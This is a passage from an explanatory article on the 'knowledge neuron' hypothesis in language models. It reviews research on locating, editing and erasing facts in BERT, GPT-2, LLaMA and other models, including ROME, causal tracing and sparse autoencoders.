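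Another participant replied that developers would first need an exhaustive list of what the model should not know, which the participant considered a deal-breaker, and then a way to delete it all without breaking the network. The same participant doubted that the results for simple facts say much about more advanced knowledge. This seems right, because the method needs a correct answer to compute its scores, and an understanding of how people react to flattery doesn't fit into a triple with a one-word answer the way a place of birth does.

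Hubinger's uses also require that almost none of the erased knowledge remains, but erasure lowered the typical probability of a right answer about citizenship only from 3.6 to 2.6 percent. Hubinger later added a note to the post calling Christiano's scepticism reasonable, but maintained that finding even the first 40 percent of where a fact is stored would be progress.

### ROME and editing in larger models

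The method did not transfer well to larger models. In 2023 Yunzhi Yao and others compared ways of editing models and measured reliability, the share of edits that make the model give the new answer. The knowledge neuron method's reliability ranged from 1.66 to 47.86 percent, depending on the model and the set of facts. This may be partly because Dai and colleagues had chosen their weights of 1 and 8 for BERT.

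In 2022, Kevin Meng and others developed a stronger method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), for models that, unlike BERT, process text from left to right. They used causal tracing to look for where the model stored a fact. They ran the model on a prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the name of the head entity, so that it no longer produced the answer. Then they restored the original internal values a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the values of feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name, had the strongest effect.

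ROME then edits the second matrix of one such layer. Let *k* be the list of the layer's activations at the last token of "Ireland". By trial and error, using gradients, ROME finds a vector *d* that makes the model answer "Cork" when added to the layer's output at that point. It then changes the value slot of every neuron *i* in the layer:

*vᵢ* → *vᵢ* + *uᵢd*

The numbers *uᵢ* determine how much of *d* each slot receives. ROME scales them so that the products *kᵢuᵢ* add up to 1, which means that the layer's output for "Ireland" shifts by exactly *d*. Many choices of *u* would do this. ROME picks the one that disturbs the layer's output on ordinary text least, based on statistics of which neurons tend to be active together:

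*u* = C⁻¹*k* / (*k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*)

Here C is a matrix that contains the average product of activations for each pair of neurons. If a layer has two neurons that are equally active on average, and the average product of their activations is zero, C cancels out. In that case, *k* = (3, 1) gives *u* = (0.3, 0.1), and an input with activations *k* gets all of *d*, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. An input with activations (0, 2) gets only 0.2 of *d*.

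Dai and colleagues' update has the same form within each layer. Their *d* is 8*t′* − *t*, and their *uᵢ* is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for the rest. ROME calculates both *d* and *uᵢ* instead of fixing them in advance, and spreads the edit over thousands of neurons. In tests by Meng and others, ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts and mostly left other entities alone. Earlier methods, including Dai and colleagues', did not achieve both. Niu and others later found that ROME's edits often fail for synonyms and reversed statements.

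ROME targets the entity more precisely than the relation. Because *k* comes from the entity's name, the edit takes effect whenever that name appears, and researchers have since seen edited models give the new answer to quite different questions about the same entity.

### Does finding the fact help to edit it?

Causal tracing was less exact than ROME's edit, though the edit's success seemed to confirm that the tracing had found the right place. *But is it really in Rome?* points out that the tracing restores ten layers at a time and that the effect spreads over several consecutive feed-forward layers, while ROME changes only one.

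In 2023 Peter Hase and others tested the connection directly by editing facts at different layers and checking whether the edits worked better where tracing had found a stronger effect. The tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit, and edits often worked in layers where tracing gave no reason to expect the fact. This can happen because every layer adds to the same running total, so an edit in one layer can override an answer that came from another. Christiano's objection to the updates in BERT relies on the same property.

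Finding the right parameters could still limit the damage that edits do, so some recent work has returned to editing individual neurons. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (2025) attributes the forgetting that follows many successive edits to methods like ROME, which change whole layers or blocks and so disturb neurons unrelated to the fact. Its method, NMKE, changes only selected neurons in each edit. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* reports that only 1 percent of neurons contribute significantly to a given piece of knowledge, and its method trains only those. It also reports that facts with similar relations use many of the same neurons, so even a narrow edit can damage related facts.

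The benefit looks small when the new information contradicts the old, as it always does when correcting a wrong fact. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) tested edits of 10, 100 and 1,000 conflicting facts, restricted to 4,000, 8,000 or 20,000 neurons. Choosing the neurons carefully gave a slight advantage over existing editing methods, but the model lost old knowledge under every strategy, and changing the number of neurons did not reliably help.

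In a small replication, *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 prompts in a single layer of 3,072 neurons. Silencing the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas erasing a fact requires lowering it. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons mostly promote common function words and that silencing them removes their interference with the fact.

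The test used the top 20 neurons for each prompt and skipped the comparison across different wordings of the same fact, which is the step that separates knowledge neurons from other high-scoring neurons. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the printed formula, in which silencing a neuron with a high positive score alone lowers the probability of the answer. The ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, or the 20 neurons may behave differently together than one at a time. In either case, using such a ranking to erase facts would have made the model better at recalling them.

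## Whether the neurons store knowledge

Saying that a neuron stores a fact can mean several things. The weakest reading is that the neuron affects whether the model gives the right answer. A stronger one is that the fact is located in this neuron and a few others, and the rest of the model only retrieves it. The strongest is that these neurons hold this fact and no other. Dai and colleagues' suppression test supports the weakest reading, but the term "knowledge neuron" suggests a stronger one.

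Critics use the name "knowledge neuron thesis" for the broader view that models recall facts from feed-forward weights that work like a key-value memory. This could be true of whole layers even if no neuron holds a fact. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes how to construct such a layer without needing one neuron per fact. If the query is the key for Ireland, it matches that key strongly and the others weakly, so the weighted sum of the stored values is close to the value for Dublin. The construction shows only that a feed-forward layer can work this way, and trained layers may work differently.

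### Neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method picks out knowledge in particular by applying it to grammar, with the same thresholds and version of BERT. They took 1,000 sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and treated the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") as the missing word. They put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs into all 1,000 sentences and searched for that pair's neurons.

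Neuron 1094 in layer 9 appeared for every pair with "these" or "those" and for no singular pair. Neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared for 93 percent of the pairs with "this" and 75 percent of the pairs with "that" (an appendix table gives 88 and 81 percent), and for no plural pair. Niu and colleagues called it the singular neuron. They set aside neuron 1835 in layer 11, which appeared for 92 percent of the pairs with "this" and 90 percent of the pairs with "that", because it also appeared, very strongly, for 3 percent of the pairs with "these".

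Niu and colleagues found that silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of all the plural words they tried, including "two", "several" and "various", which they hadn't used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can grammatically go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but is more often used with plurals. They infer that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

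Silencing the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice of determiner. The share of sentences in which BERT preferred the correct form fell from 100 percent to 94.8 percent. In three similar tests, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

The grammar neurons are in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and they recur across prompts about as consistently. Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism handles both grammar and facts. The shared location is weak evidence for this, because the attribution score may be higher in the top layers whatever the task.

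These results show that a successful search is not evidence of knowledge, because the method also finds neurons that promote a class of words. The appendix supports this. When the missing word was the noun instead of the determiner, so that the right answer varied from sentence to sentence, the search in BERT listed more than 20 neurons each for singular and plural. The determiner task, which gave the neater result, had only four possible answers, and a search for a single fact has only one. None of this shows that facts are spread out, because a model could keep its grammar in a few neurons and each of its facts in a few others.

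### Reversed facts and synonyms

Niu and colleagues also tested edits made with ROME, the method that changes a whole feed-forward layer. After one edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

They then built two larger tests from ParaRel. One reversed the relation between countries and capitals. The other tested synonyms by replacing fields of work with occupations. If an edited model gives Anaxagoras's field as linguistics, for example, it should also call him a linguist. ROME's edits succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time on the original prompts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, but the scores for reversed facts and synonyms were much lower.

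Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that the knowledge neuron thesis is at best an oversimplification. The synonym failures support this better than the reversal failures do, since anyone who knows that dentists treat toothaches also knows that they treat tooth pain. In the reversal example, "Italy" would be a correct continuation even if the edit had fully succeeded, because Rome is still the capital of Italy. A model might also store the two directions of a relation separately.

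An edit that fails either test shows that ROME didn't write the new fact the way training would have, but it doesn't show how the model stored the original one. The conclusion also depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowledge has to survive synonyms and reversal, a lookup table may not qualify, but researchers could still look for where the table is in the model.

### Different wordings, different neurons

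Dai and colleagues discarded neurons that scored high on only a few wordings of a fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how much the neurons for different wordings overlap. They ran three attribution methods, including Dai and colleagues', on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they divided the number of neurons found for at least two wordings by the number found for any wording. If a fact's wordings yield 100 different neurons and 3 of them are found for at least two wordings, the score is 0.03.

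They labelled a fact inconsistent if its score was below a threshold. All three methods agreed on this label for 42 percent of the facts in GPT-2, 55 percent in LLaMA2-7b and 77 percent in LLaMA3-8b. These percentages depend on the chosen threshold, but the overlap in LLaMA3-8b was low on both sides of it. With Dai and colleagues' method, the average score was 0.03 for inconsistent facts and only 0.16 for consistent ones.

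Low overlap alone proves little, since single prompts also bring up neurons that respond to wording. An erasing experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues set the value slots of different groups of neurons to zero, with these results for LLaMA3-8b:

| Facts | Erased neurons | Success, same wording | Success, other wordings | Unrelated answers intact | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
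| Consistent | from one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | from all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | from one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | from all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | high and steady across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons identified with one wording of a question hardly affected the model's answers to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons identified with all the wordings did affect them, but it also more than doubled perplexity. Chen and colleagues conclude that for these facts the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact, a view they call query localization.

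For the last row of the table, however, they chose neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little between wordings, a method similar to Dai and colleagues' filter. Erasing these neurons worked on other wordings nearly as often as erasing everything, and did little damage. So even inconsistent facts seem to have some neurons that matter however the question is worded. But no success score in the table exceeds 0.40, so most of the erasures failed.

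Chen and colleagues also weakened the strongest attention scores for each prompt. This lowered the activations of that prompt's own knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer, while neurons from other wordings and random neurons changed little. They take this to mean that attention selects which neurons express a fact. Much of the result follows from how transformers work, because information about Ireland reaches the answer's position only through attention. A neuron there that responds to Ireland will become less active when it receives less of that information.

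### Backup neurons

Different prompts may lead to different neurons because the model has several ways to produce the same answer. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, call such neurons degenerate, biologists' term for different parts that can do the same job. They grouped each fact's neurons by how strongly they are connected, kept each group that could express the fact by itself, and silenced every combination of these groups. In GPT-2, silencing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32 percent on average, and silencing all of them lowered it by 55.60 percent.

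If the groups' contributions added up, silencing some of them would on average have half the effect of silencing all, or about 28 percent. The actual fall was much smaller, which suggests that the remaining groups make up for the silenced ones. The selection favours this outcome because it keeps only groups that work alone, so the experiment is better evidence that backups exist than of how common they are.

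Backup neurons make suppression tests harder to interpret. The modest average fall in Dai and colleagues' test could mean that the silenced neurons matter little, or that others took over. Either way, the model does not depend on those four neurons alone to produce the answer.

### Recall at the entity's name

Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the position of the blank, but much of a model's recall may happen at other positions. In *Fact Finding*, a Google DeepMind study, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) examined how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used prompts about 1,500 athletes, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

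Early attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the athlete. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then build a vector from which a linear calculation can extract the sport. Nanda and colleagues could not trace this lookup to particular neurons, or even to one layer.

They had hoped to explain the lookup neuron by neuron and thought they had fallen short. They acknowledge that failing to find a simple structure doesn't prove there is none, and they studied only one attribute with three possible values. But if BERT works in a similar way, it begins to recall facts about Ireland at the word "Ireland", and Dai and colleagues' method doesn't examine the neurons there. The top-layer neurons at the blank would then help turn information that is already there into a word. Silencing them would lower the probability of "Dublin" even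 if they had never stored the fact.

Other researchers trace whole circuits, meaning the connected parts of a model that together produce an answer. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium and Large, a fact involves feed-forward layers at several depths as well as attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) defines three kinds of head:

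- A mover head carries information from the entity's name to the last position.
- A relation head attends to the words for the relation and brings up many words that would suit it.
- A mixture head does both.

A division of labour like this could explain why Baku shares both of Dublin's neurons. Suppose one part of the model promotes words connected with Ireland, such as "Dublin", "Irish" and "Guinness", and another promotes the names of capitals. The model would then predict "Dublin" because both parts promote it, even though neither contains the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital. The shared neurons could belong to the part that promotes capitals.

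### Neurons with several meanings

A model may well encode more facts than it has neurons, in which case some facts have to share neurons. Four neurons can represent only four facts if each fact has its own neuron, but six if each fact uses a different pair. Each neuron then helps represent three facts, and silencing it weakens all three. Researchers call this kind of sharing superposition.

To separate the overlapping patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned patterns called features. Ideally, it would recover the six pairs in the example. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used ParaRel to compare features with knowledge neurons in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Removing one strongly active feature lowered the probability of the answer by about 60 percent, roughly three times as much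 as silencing one neuron.

They also selected the features and neurons for five relations and measured how these responded to sets of 2,591 facts, varying the share that came from the five relations. The features became more active as this share rose. The neurons were clearly active even when it was zero, which is evidence against the claim that they hold only their own facts. (The test pools whole relations, so it doesn't show that a feature corresponds to a single fact either.)

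Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tested erasing them through features or neurons. Erasing through features scored about 0.7 on whether the erasure carried over to other wordings, compared with 0.25 for neurons. On whether the models still answered unrelated questions correctly, features scored about 0.7 and neurons 0.2.

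The comparison is somewhat uneven. The features with the largest effect come from the hidden state after a feed-forward layer, which also contains the output of attention and all earlier layers, so removing one can take away more than any single neuron contributes. The method also replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which may itself lower the probability. Features taken from the neurons' own activations are a fairer comparison, and as a group they still had a clearly larger effect than the neurons.

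### Other languages and images

A neuron that only promotes the written word "Dublin" should be of little use in Korean or Japanese, so neurons that affect a fact in many languages would be better candidates for storing it. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, searched four models for such neurons, using 7,849 facts in seven languages. They favoured neurons whose attribution scores were high and consistent across wordings and languages, and found a large share of them in the last few layers.

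In LLaMA3, they tried to erase facts by zeroing these neurons' value slots and tested the result in all seven languages. The erasure succeeded 68 percent of the time, against 41 percent for an equal number of random neurons. But only 10 percent of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, so the edit was too destructive to show where a fact is stored. The gap between the chosen and the random neurons still suggests that the chosen ones matter more.

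Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, tested MiniGPT-4, a model that describes pictures, on 90 photographs. They digitally removed an object from each photograph and looked for neurons whose activation dropped and whose gradients tied them to the object's name. When they added noise to these neurons, the model's caption for one photograph changed from describing a brown bear on a rocky outcrop to describing a dark-haired man. But recognising a bear is different from recalling a fact about bears. The location of the neurons also depended on the method used to find them. Sato and Takagi's method picked mostly neurons in the middle and later layers, while one older method picked mostly early layers and another mostly the final layer.

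### Neurons as parts of a circuit

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for studying neurons. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of neurons that control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Fixing all neurons outside such a set at their average activation should preserve the model's choice of verb form, and fixing the set itself should destroy it. About 200 neurons came close to meeting both conditions, which makes neurons about as compact a unit of description as features.

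Earlier comparisons had favoured features over neurons partly because they used the output of the feed-forward layer instead of the activations of its neurons. Arora and colleagues found that using the output makes circuits about 100 times larger. Replacing integrated gradients with a better attribution method closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

They then turned to facts, with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons had high attribution scores. They manually picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

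Rescaling one neuron in the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. This is much clearer evidence than the average changes in BERT that a single neuron can affect a factual answer. But because this neuron works across many states, it can't be where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Other neurons in the circuit are not specific to this fact either. One of the two in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".
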